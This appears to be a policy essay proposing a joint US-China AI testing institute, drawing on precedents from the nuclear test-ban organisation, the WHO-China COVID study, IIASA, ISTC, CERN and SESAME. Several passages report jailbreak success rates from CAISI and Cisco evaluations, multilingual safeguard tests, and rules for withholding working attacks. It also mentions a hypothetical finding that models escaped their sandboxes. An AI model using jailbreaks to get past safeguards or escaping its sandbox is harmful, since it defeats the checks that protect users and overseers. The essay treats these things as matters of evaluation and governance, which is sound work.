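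An AI institute should copy this rule for its research papers, such as one proposing a better way to count attempts. The rule wouldn't work for test results, because a government that disliked a score of 62% could cite the disclaimer to dismiss it as only the authors' opinion.

### Giving every member the data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It still isn't in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, haven't done so. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring system, and its International Data Centre analyses the signals.

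The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) requires its organisation to give every member all the data, "both raw and processed". Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, final judgements about what an event was "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties".

The centre still does a lot of analysis. Its staff locate each event, estimate the uncertainty and screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear. They also score each event on how well it meets the screening criteria. A member that prefers other criteria can have the centre apply them to the same data, or install its own software there, and the results count as that member's work. If the centre's experts help one member identify an event, the others can see the analysis too.

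The system worked quickly when North Korea tested a bomb on September 3, 2017. According to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), stations detected the event at 03:30 UTC and member states got the data immediately. The first automatic analysis followed about an hour later, and refined versions within six hours. Two days after the test, human analysts used data from 131 seismic stations to issue a bulletin that placed the event near North Korea's test site. The CTBTO raised its magnitude estimate from 5.8 to 6.1 and called the event consistent with a man-made explosion.

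The CTBTO didn't call North Korea's explosion nuclear. Its stations never found the airborne radioactivity needed to confirm that, and the decision belonged to the member states in any case. In the CTBTO's *Remarks by the Executive Secretary at the Resumed Forty-Eighth Session* (2017), the organisation's head condemned the "announced nuclear test", relying on North Korea's own statement for the word "nuclear", which the data couldn't confirm.

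This was an easy case because North Korea boasted about the test. It is good evidence that a joint body can get data to rivals within hours, but it doesn't show what happens when a government denies that it ran a test.

### A report that both sides had to approve

In January 2021, a joint team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) with China's agreement began four weeks of work in Wuhan on the origins of COVID-19. The team's report, published that March (WHO, 2021), lists 17 Chinese and 17 international members, with a leader from each side. China had seen the names of the ten outside experts beforehand and said it had no objection. All members had an equal say, and the team reached its conclusions jointly.

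The team was balanced, but its Chinese and international members did not have equal access to the evidence. Chinese researchers had carried out the underlying studies, and the report gives their methods and results "as presented" by them. The international members spent their first two weeks in quarantine, during which they could talk to their Chinese colleagues only by video or telephone.

The team rated four ways the virus could have reached people. It considered an intermediate animal host "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterpart had agreed to mention the laboratory hypothesis only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

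On the day the report came out, WHO's own director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had had trouble getting raw data and that the laboratory hypothesis needed more investigation. Fourteen countries also complained about delays and incomplete data. The report counts 174 people in Wuhan who fell ill in December 2019. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, had already told Reuters that the team had asked for the raw data on those cases and received only a summary.

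Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, answered the complaints at a press conference, transcribed in the National Health Commission's *WHO-convened Global Study of the Origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2021). He said that Chinese and foreign experts had analysed the same information together in Wuhan, but that under Chinese law some of it "cannot be taken away or photographed", partly to protect patients' privacy. He thought it unrealistic and scientifically unnecessary for the experts to read every original record, and said they had needed a database instead.

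Liang and Dwyer may both have described the same arrangement accurately. The foreign experts could look at a database, but they couldn't check the records behind it or take the data home. That might be enough for colleagues who trust each other, but a suspicious reader couldn't tell whether somebody had left out inconvenient cases.

Liang also explained why the report appeared seven weeks after the two sides presented their main findings on February 9. The experts had to agree on the text across several time zones and make the Chinese and English versions match. Both sides had to approve the report, and there was no deadline.

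Four years later, a WHO advisory group of 27 independent experts reported that much of the information it needed was still missing, and Tedros said that all hypotheses remained open (WHO, 2025). According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), WHO still wanted China to provide hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information about work and biosafety at the city's laboratories.

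Even this later group disagreed on some points. One member resigned and three asked for their names to be removed from the report, according to Global News. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the original 27 members wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin, but that certainty is impossible without more data. The joint team may therefore have been right about the most likely route, though its confidence about the laboratory didn't last.

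The publication rule is only partly to blame for this. Liang said that hospitals and laboratories hadn't kept every early sample, and no rule could have recovered the missing ones. But the arrangement let each side veto the wording and gave neither a right to the other's data. An AI institute needs to give both sides that right, with no veto over the wording.

### Publishing without asking

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, to publish evaluations of Chinese models, many of which it can download without asking permission. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the first, from September 2025. Testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When they used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model responded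 to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The presentation made the DeepSeek evaluation easy for Beijing to dismiss. Lutnick praised a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included one American reaction that the evaluation "confirms what people have long warned". Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, called the report politics disguised as science.

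There is also the technical objection that CAISI didn't test DeepSeek's risk-control system. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's researchers had published a safety assessment of their R1 model in *Nature*. They rated the bare model as moderately safe, about level with OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and said that the risk-control system made it much safer. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the models instead of using DeepSeek's own service.

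CAISI's choice was reasonable, since criminals can download the models too. Independent researchers had also found R1 easy to jailbreak. In January 2025 a team at Cisco, an American technology company, tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American model that anyone can download, failed to block 96% of the same prompts, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%. So how bad a Chinese model looks depends a lot on which American models the testers compare it with.

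The later reports are more careful and sometimes complimentary. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, although DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check its set-up. It also found that V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

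CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, prints the Chinese developer's claims next to CAISI's comments on them. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. CAISI also warned that results could differ on Z.ai's own service, especially for safeguards. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their companies' outer filters switched on, while CAISI ran the downloaded Chinese models on its own servers.

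A sceptical Chinese reader would still have to take some of this on trust. On a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps secret, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers couldn't have trained on the secret test, so its much larger gap may be more accurate. But CAISI could have written a test that happens to suit American models, and nobody outside CAISI can check whether it did.

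Publishing alone is fast and needs no negotiation, but the government can stop it at any time. In June, for example, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its publications. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out anyway, but Chinese readers may wonder whether officials decide which results to release.

### Methods, scores, transcripts or verdicts?

CAISI's work on V4 involved several steps between the test and the headline. The testers began with transcripts, marked each answer and calculated a percentage for each benchmark. They then combined the benchmarks with a statistical model, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

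p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. On CAISI's version of this scale, V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. A gap of that size means that GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI turned the points into a lag of about eight months, and a politician could easily turn the lag into a claim of dominance.

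A rival can dispute more at every step. The institute should therefore publish the early steps fully and leave the last ones to governments:

| Material | Member governments | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Method, including attempts allowed and marking rules | Before the test | Before the test, without the secret questions |
| Scores, with their uncertainty | At the same moment, when marking ends | In the final report, or when the developer releases the model |
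| Full transcripts | Inside the building only | Harmless extracts |
| Details of a working attack | Inside the building until the developer fixes it | Never while the attack still works |
| Verdicts, such as "too dangerous to release" | Each government's own decision | Whatever each government chooses to announce |

Keeping the transcripts in the building looks a lot like what Liang described in Wuhan, but both governments' inspectors could read the original records, not just a database that one side had prepared, and the hashes described earlier would reveal any missing entry. The institute should also follow the Data Centre's example by letting each government run its own marking program on the transcripts. If the Chinese program counted 55 correct answers where the official one counted 62, the two sides could look at the answers the programs marked differently.

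Although the institute doesn't give verdicts, its findings should be specific. If the governments have agreed on a limit of 50%, the institute should say whether a model is above it, below it or too close to call. With 100 programs, a score of 62% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the model is above the limit. A score of 55% would be too close to call. With 1,000 programs, the margin falls to about three points, and 55% would be clearly above the limit. The governments should decide whether the developer has broken a promise and what to do about it.

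Developers should agree to publication in the contract, before the test begins, so that they can't publish only the best results. The institute should also announce each test of a public model when it starts, so that people notice if no report follows. For an unreleased model, it could tell only the two governments until the model launches.

### Silence and dissent

The test-ban treaty has a much better procedure for reports than the one used in Wuhan. After inspectors visit a site, the inspected country sees the draft report and has 48 hours to comment. It can also point out information that is unrelated to the inspection and shouldn't circulate. The director-general considers its requests, adds its comments as an annex and sends the report to every member, and the country can't block it.

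Under several of the treaty's deadlines, silence counts as consent. An inspection continues after its first progress report unless a majority of the Executive Council, the treaty's governing committee, votes within 72 hours to end it. A technical change that the council recommends takes effect if no member objects within 90 days, but a single objection sends it to a conference of all members. A state that wanted to delay an AI report would much prefer the rule for technical changes, because its objection alone would be enough.

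The institute should therefore use the rule for inspections. The two governments and the developer would have a week to comment on a draft. The director would then publish the report with their comments attached, unless the institute's council voted to stop it. Under the voting rule suggested earlier, a majority must include both the United States and China, so neither could block a report alone. Together they could still withhold a result that embarrassed both, such as a finding that both countries' best models had escaped from their sandboxes. If they did, the institute should have to announce that the council had withheld a report.

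A government might also claim that the score itself is secret. The charter should rule this out by listing what a member can ask the director to remove, such as details of a developer's software or a prompt that still works.

Testers who disagree with a report should be able to say so in it. The treaty lets inspectors attach "differing observations". This gives readers more information than removing a name from the report, as happened in WHO's advisory group, because they learn why somebody disagreed, not just that somebody did. It also removes the pressure to find wording everyone can sign. A Chinese tester who thought the time limit was too short for a Chinese model could write that down, and the Americans could publish without arguing about it for seven weeks.

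National teams might abuse dissenting notes by filing one against every result that makes their country look bad. The institute could require each note to cite specific entries in the log and meet the same deadline as other comments. Testers from third countries should say whether they agree with each note. Some notes would still be political, but readers could recognize them.

### Delaying dangerous findings

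Security researchers have long had to decide when to reveal a flaw that criminals could use. Google's researchers normally give a company 90 days to fix one before publishing the details. An AI institute could do the same with a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards.

The delay should cover only the details. The institute can usually report how often an attack worked without explaining how to carry it out. For GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI published how often the model answered sensitive biological questions and how detailed its answers were, but not the questions themselves.

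Waiting doesn't help much with models that anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. CAISI also points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. For these models, the institute should withhold a new attack for as long as it works. It should still publish the failure rate, because people deciding whether to use the model need it.

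Publishing the score can sometimes be dangerous too. If the institute reported that a free model breaks into 80% of simulated networks, criminals would learn which model to download, but hospitals would also learn that they are vulnerable. Delaying publication by 30 days would let both governments warn the organisations most at risk. After that, publishing would probably do more good than harm, since criminals can test the model themselves.

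Any delay could be used to suppress a finding forever, so each should have an end date, after which the institute publishes automatically unless its council votes to extend the delay. Details of attacks that still work would be exempt, but the director should review them every 90 days and publish the number of findings withheld.

### Would this be useless in a dispute?

One objection is that governments most need a referee when they disagree, and an institute that issues no verdicts would leave them to draw opposite conclusions from the same numbers. The test-ban organisation faced almost exactly this situation in February 2026, when the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020.

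On February 6, CTBTO (2026) stated that its system had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. Eleven days later, a US official put the event's magnitude at 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The same day, CTBTO (2026) reported that its stations had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tonnes of TNT, the smallest explosion the system can reliably identify, and the organisation said it couldn't determine their cause from this data alone.

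China called the accusation "completely groundless", and the United States didn't withdraw it. The objection is therefore partly right, because the data didn't settle the dispute. But a power to issue verdicts wouldn't have helped, since the organisation didn't have enough evidence for one. An outside expert told NPR there was no strong, conclusive evidence either way (Connecticut Public, 2026). The organisation's members at least had the same record to argue about. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23 in Kazakhstan, part of the organisation's own network.

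The organisation should have given the measurements first. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets the organisation's two statements side by side. They don't contradict each other, but the earlier one sounds much more like an acquittal. An AI institute should not announce that it "found no dangerous capability" when the test was too weak to find one. It should say what the test could have detected.

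The joint WHO-China study of COVID-19's origins is a useful comparison because it did give a verdict, that a laboratory leak was "extremely unlikely", and WHO's director-general questioned it the same day. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a virus's origin is harder to establish than an explosion's. Still, the agreed wording didn't persuade governments that already distrusted China, and it made the rest of the report easier to attack.

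The treaty's drafters didn't expect data to settle every dispute. Once the treaty is in force, a member that suspects a secret test can request an inspection, which needs 30 votes on the 51-member Executive Council. The council will then consider whether anyone has broken the treaty. This leaves the political decision to the council and keeps the scientists out of it. The organisation couldn't do any of this in February because the treaty isn't in force.

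An AI institute has an advantage here because its testers can run a model again, which is impossible with an explosion from 2020. Either government should be entitled to one retest of any disputed result within 30 days, with new questions and a different joint team. The developer would have to keep the tested version for a year and use its cryptographic commitment to prove that the weights hadn't changed. A second score close to the first would make it much harder for the objecting government to blame the testers.

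## What happens when the member states fall out?

A retest is possible only while both governments take part. In 1982 the US government withdrew its support from IIASA. The institute survived, although Britain left and the Soviet Union nearly did.

### How IIASA lost its American money

In 1981 Ronald Reagan's new administration proposed halving the budget for the National Science Foundation's international programmes. The foundation's international division responded by ending all its funding for IIASA. According to McDonald, the division said that it had other priorities, that the Soviets gave too little in return and that the research was poor. The complaint about quality is doubtful, because outside reviews the foundation commissioned in 1976 and 1979 had supported continued funding.

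Philip Handler, who had negotiated IIASA's charter and still ran the National Academy of Sciences, protested to the administration and Congress. Several hundred American scientists and several Western European governments also objected, and Congress restored the money for 1982. The administration cut the money again from its next budget and this time also cited national security, soon after the spying allegation against Belozerov. Congress again rejected the original complaints but left the security question to the president, though it doubted that anyone had fully evaluated the evidence.

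In March 1982 Frank Press, the academy's new president, told the White House that the academy had reviewed classified documents and still thought it should stay. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that the government was withdrawing its support completely. He wrote that staying would be particularly inappropriate while the United States was protesting against martial law in Poland. The academy then gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

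An institute can answer a complaint about poor research by doing better research, but IIASA could do nothing about martial law in Poland. The founders of an AI institute should also expect political disputes outside its control, perhaps over Taiwan or tariffs.

### How it survived

IIASA's members were academies and committees, so the United States could keep its seat if another American organisation took it over. Charles Maechling, the lawyer from the original negotiations, led a group looking for one. The academy and the administration promised that they would neither help nor obstruct it. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Massachusetts, which took over on January 1, 1983. It raised $1.15 million for that year from private foundations and companies, without government support. This covered 57% of the American dues.

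According to IIASA's *Governance*, the charter makes meeting financial obligations a condition of membership, and the Council votes on whether to end a country's membership. The Council could have used this power against the Americans, but it held an emergency session in April 1982 to reaffirm its support for the institute and then put up with years of partial payment.

IIASA's charter gave the Americans a way to stay. The Soviet Union came closer to leaving, and it stayed because of Gvishiani's political connections. Premier Aleksei Kosygin, his father-in-law and an early supporter of IIASA, had died in 1980. The Soviets found it hard to justify paying when the US government wasn't, and in 1982 senior officials decided to withdraw. Gvishiani got Communist Party secretaries to lobby his new boss, Guri Marchuk, who then persuaded Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief and soon the Soviet leader, that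 the country should stay.

### What the crisis cost

Britain's Royal Society left IIASA, citing the American withdrawal and a "lack of intellectual merit" in the research plan. It later took back the criticism of the research but never rejoined. Another British body, the Fellowship of Engineering, agreed to replace it but couldn't find the money. McDonald calls the American Academy's fundraising unique in the institute's history and credits much of it to private American foundations. French support also dwindled, and the Council ended France's membership in 1993.

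Partial payment also spread. The Council raised dues by about 5% a year to keep up with Austrian inflation, but the Soviets kept paying their 1982 amount of $1.92 million. By 1986 full dues for a superpower had reached about $2.35 million, so the Soviets were paying 82% of that. Most Eastern European members cut their hard-currency payments, as the Americans had done. The Council eventually lowered the official dues for 1987 to match what members were paying.

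The US government was slow to resume funding. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz agreed to consider funding individual projects. The American Academy requested $500,000 for six projects in October 1985, and the National Security Council rejected the application 17 months later. Later applications succeeded, and the National Science Foundation's support grew from $455,000 in fiscal year 1987 to $845,000 in 1989. But because the projects needed security clearance as well as the usual scientific review, each review took 14 or 15 months, long enough that an AI developer can release several models in that time.

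In 1989 the American Academy told the government that it would leave IIASA unless Washington restored full dues by the end of the year. The State Department replied in August that policy hadn't changed, but the Cold War was ending and opposition was fading. An official recalled that when the institute came up at earlier meetings, "fifty folks from DOD would show up to argue against it".

The US government had also found a use for IIASA. At a climate conference in November, the United States opposed targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, arguing that too little was known about how to make the cuts and what they would cost. President George H. W. Bush asked his science adviser, Allan Bromley, to create something that could find out, and officials considered adapting IIASA for part of the job. On December 28, Bromley said that Bush was determined to take part. The government still refused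 to pay ordinary dues, but by May 1990 it had offered enough for the American Academy to commit to staying.

The research programme then moved towards subjects Washington wanted: global environmental change and economic reform in former communist countries. The other members were also interested in global change, so the shift was not simply a concession to Washington. But a government that has stopped paying can bargain over the research agenda before it starts again, and this would be a bigger problem for an AI institute whose agenda decided whose models it tested.

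### IIASA today

The United States and Russia both still belong to IIASA, whose *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 19 member organisations at the end of 2025. According to IIASA's page about Russia, the Russian Academy of Sciences holds the seat it inherited from the Soviet academy. Russia makes little use of it. IIASA counts five projects with Russian sponsors between 2021 and 2025, and 13 visits from Russia. Its *United States of America* dashboard counts 60 projects with American sponsors and 94 visits. Many Russians still take part as individuals, and they are one of the largest national groups on the staff.

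According to IIASA, the National Science Foundation has replaced the National Academy of Sciences as the American member and also pays the contribution. This makes American membership more fragile, because a president could order a government agency to resign, whereas in 1982 Keyworth could only suggest that the academy do so.

IIASA's membership contributions fell 22%, from €11.4 million in 2024 to €8.9 million in 2025, and some employees temporarily gave up money to help the institute save. IIASA rates disruption by outside political and financial decisions as its greatest risk. It has a five-year grant from the United States, and China will double its dues from 2026. Contracts and grants already bring in about 71% of its income. An AI institute couldn't make up for lost dues this way, because its most obvious customers would be the companies it tests.

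### Russia leaves a centre in Moscow

The International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) lost Russia as its host country. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia signed an agreement in 1992 to set it up in Moscow, where it paid for civilian projects that employed former Soviet weapons scientists. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* reports more than 4,500 projects and over $1.6 billion in funding.

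President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal in August 2010. According to Schweitzer (2012), Russian officials said that the centre had done its job and that the country no longer needed foreign aid programmes reaching into its national security establishment. Medvedev's office gave six months' notice. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the centre had 355 Russian projects worth about $155 million at the time, and that its director hoped to wind them down over several years. The Moscow office closed in July 2015, almost five years after the order.

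Russia could leave the ISTC by presidential decree partly because its parliament had never ratified the agreement. NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* notes that the agreement had applied only provisionally since 1994. Reagan had more difficulty ending US support for IIASA, because Congress restored the funding once before he succeeded. The short written agreement proposed earlier for an AI institute would be closer to the Russian case, because an American president could probably cancel it alone. Congress could make leaving harder by writing several years of dues into law.

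The remaining members moved the centre to Kazakhstan. They initialled a new agreement in June 2015, according to ISTC's *Kazakhstan becomes home to International Science and Technology Center*, and Kazakhstan signed it that December. The centre took on a broader security mission, but it had lost the country with most of the scientists it was created to help. ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement* states that the centre also handed the records of its Russian work to two Russian archives. An AI institute that gave a departing member the only copy of its test records could not defend its old results.

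### CERN keeps one door open

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended Russia's participation. Russia wasn't a member, but about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, with 16 member countries.

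CERN's cooperation agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. CERN (2023) announced that it would let the Belarusian agreement end in June 2024 and the Russian one on November 30. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that scientists who already had passes could keep working until then, but that CERN issued no new ones to people from Russian institutions. The deadline affected about 500 people. According to The Moscow Times (2024), around 90 others had moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue, because CERN was cutting ties with Russian institutions, not Russian citizens. Some of those who hadn't moved lost both their jobs and their right to live in the area.

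CERN kept its separate agreement with JINR, though the two had stopped holding joint conferences and sitting on each other's committees in 2022. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that both the agreement and the restrictions remain in force. A physicist in Dubna can therefore still work with CERN as an employee of JINR, but not as an employee of a Russian university. A similar distinction saved American membership of IIASA. In both cases, scientists could carry on because they belonged to an organisation that wasn't simply part of the government in dispute.

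ITER, the international fusion project in France, did not change Russia's participation after the invasion of Ukraine, according to Science|Business. Russia is a full member and builds parts of the reactor, so its partners would have found Russia hard to replace. The United States and China would be as hard to replace in an AI institute, which gives the other members a good reason not to expel either.

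### SESAME and the unpaid pledge

SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan that produces intense X-rays for studying materials, has both Iran and Israel as members. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey promised a combined $20 million towards building it. They did so even though assassins had killed two members of SESAME's Iranian delegation (*SESAME participants put politics aside to fund synchrotron*, Physics Today, 2012). Sanctions made it very difficult for Iran to send its $5 million, and a decade later it still hadn't paid. SESAME let Iran stay, raised money elsewhere and opened to researchers in 2017.

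Iran and Israel fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. Both were still members of SESAME when its council met in Grenoble in May 2026, according to ESRF (2026), the French laboratory that hosted the meeting. In July Jordan's air defences shot down four missiles fired from Iran, a Jordanian military source told The Jordan Times (2026).

This is remarkable, but it's weaker evidence for an AI institute than it seems. Neither country loses much if the other's scientists take X-rays of a protein or an old manuscript. Both would have much more reason to leave if SESAME tested their weapons software.

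### What to write into the charter

A year's notice of withdrawal would be reasonable, since six months was far too little for the ISTC. But a notice period can only protect money and jobs. Another order from Washington like the one of June 12 could cut off access to American models the same day, whatever the charter required.

The United States and China should each deposit a year's dues when they join, to cover the notice period if they stop paying. If each pays a third of a $50 million budget, each deposit would be $16.7 million. A member that paid only 57% of its dues would leave a gap of $7.2 million a year, which its deposit would cover for a little over two years. The US government stayed out of IIASA for much longer than that, so the deposit would only give the institute time to find other money or cut costs.

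Asking the other members to cover the gap works only when the gap is small. In 2022 CERN excused Ukraine from part of its dues and divided the 500,000-franc shortfall among its member states in proportion to what they already paid. If an AI institute did this after the United States left, China's share would rise from $16.7 million to $25 million, half the budget. Americans would have good reason to call it a Chinese institute. No member should pay more than 40% of the budget, even if the institute has to shrink.

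SESAME's experience also suggests that a member should keep its vote if it tries to pay but another member's sanctions prevent it, and that the institute should hold its money in more than one country. Otherwise the United States could put China in arrears by sanctioning a bank.

Each country should name a substitute member in advance. The American Academy could serve again, although it would have to refuse money from AI companies. A Chinese substitute would be mostly a formality, since no Chinese academy is likely to stay after Beijing decides to leave. Even an American substitute could supply only people and money and couldn't overrule an export order, so the institute would lose access to some of the models it most needed to test.

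Staff should have contracts with the institute that continue after their country leaves, and the host country should let them stay for at least a year. Their governments might still order them home. The institute should replace any secret test questions that departing staff have seen.

When a government gives notice that it is leaving, the institute should delete any model weights it holds from that country, with witnesses from both sides. It should keep the transcripts, because otherwise a government could leave to erase an embarrassing result. The host could store them encrypted, with the key split so that nobody could open them without both the institute and the government whose model they concern. Published reports should stay public, and contracts should still require developers to keep tested models for a year.

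The charter should also say which work continues during a quarrel:

| Event | Work that stops | Work that continues |
|---|---|---|
| A government pays only part of its dues | New hiring, once half the deposit is gone | All tests |
| A government withholds its models or testers | Joint tests of both countries' unreleased models | Research on methods, tests of models that anyone can download, incident reports |
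| A government gives notice | Its access to new secret results | The same reduced work, with its substitute if it has one |

When one country stops cooperating, tests of both countries' unreleased models should stop automatically, though this may seem unfair to the other. China wouldn't keep offering its models after the United States had withdrawn its own, and an automatic rule saves the Council an argument about who is to blame. The reduced programme should last no more than two years unless the Council votes to extend it. Without a limit, both governments could keep a harmless institute going indefinitely and claim to be cooperating.

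### Is survival a good measure of success?

McDonald, who worked at IIASA, judges that it succeeded as a bridge because scientists from East and West kept working together there for decades. Most of his evidence is about this collaboration. For example, the American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin met there in 1981 and wrote at least thirteen papers together before they left. But he found little evidence that the resulting understanding systematically reached policymakers. Zuckerman, one of IIASA's founders, was harsher, writing in 1988 that there was so far "little to boast about" on East-West understanding.

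IIASA's research had more influence than its friendships did. From 1986 the UN Economic Commission for Europe used RAINS, IIASA's computer model of acid rain, as the main scientific support for negotiations on air pollution. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev largely ignored an IIASA project on economic reform, but Boris Yeltsin made more use of it and appointed one of its participants, Petr Aven, as a Russian minister in 1991. IIASA also claims, without giving evidence, that a water pollution study from the 1980s is still the basis of modern water policy design in Japan, the United States and the former Soviet Union.

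RAINS is the most encouraging precedent for an AI institute, because the negotiators were already discussing limits and needed calculations they could all use. It also shows why it matters that an institute survives a dispute between its members. The negotiators began using RAINS while the US government was still refusing to pay for IIASA, and couldn't have if IIASA had closed in 1982.

Still, a joint project can succeed without lasting long. The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of two explosions, and it helped get two treaties ratified. An AI institute that survived many crises over twenty years but changed nothing would have achieved less.

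The Council should review the institute every five years and ask each government which decisions the institute's findings had changed. The written replies that governments must send the institute would provide some of the evidence, though officials might exaggerate its influence to justify the dues, or hide it to avoid admitting that a rival's testers were right. If neither government could name one such decision after ten years, the members should close the institute and take back their deposits.

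## Would a network of national institutes do the job better?

Governments that don't want a joint institute could link the testing bodies they already have. The United States and its allies began doing this for AI in 2024. Rival states have done something similar for chemical weapons, where American, Russian and Chinese laboratories have all belonged to one testing network.

### The International Network

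The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China has never been a member. The members set up the network in November 2024, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and Britain is its coordinator for 2026. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the members dropped the word "safety". They now describe their work as measurement science.

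The members work together mainly through joint exercises, which they run with their own staff. The first was a small pilot in October and November 2024, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used easy public benchmarks because they wanted to study the testing, not the model. Two of the benchmarks produced clear disagreements:

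| Institute | School maths, first result | School maths, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than six points. They shared their code and read the transcripts together to find out why. Their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text in different ways, and the institutes had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected for these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

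Debugging couldn't remove the gap in reading comprehension scores, because the testers had chosen different methods. The benchmark includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to test whether the model makes something up. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions. The Americans let it reason first and spent extra time improving their instructions, and their score was more than nine points above Britain's. If the governments had agreed on a limit of 80%, the model would have exceeded it in the American test but not in the British one.

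These were friendly institutes whose experts met every week to discuss a free model and a public test. If an American and a Chinese laboratory had found the same gap, each would probably have suspected the other of cheating before anyone looked for a bug. Encouragingly, though, the institutes explained both disagreements by sharing code and transcripts, which didn't require a permanent institute.

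### Ten languages and two anonymous models

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the exercise, which tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language checked its marking.

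On average, one model gave an acceptable answer 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, but none was more than about 10 to 15 points behind. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of those prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, scores were lower in English than in the other languages.

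The AI judge was less reliable than the testers wanted, disagreeing with the human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. Most often, a model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge treated the warning as enough. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a professional. The judge approved, but the human marker thought the answer encouraged the user. Such unreliability is a problem for tests inside enclaves, where a program has to do the marking.

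What counts as harmful also depends on local law. Canada, which marked the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* didn't test anything because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. American and Chinese testers would disagree about much more than copyright, especially political speech. They should limit their tests to conduct that both countries punish, such as fraud.

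Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate cyber test of Mistral Large. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on all the prompts beforehand, which saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results.

Vij and colleagues name the two models in the language tests but don't reveal which got which score. Withholding this is understandable in an exercise about methods, and it probably made the work easier to agree on. But a government couldn't use an anonymous score to decide whether a rival's model was safe.

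### Testing agents

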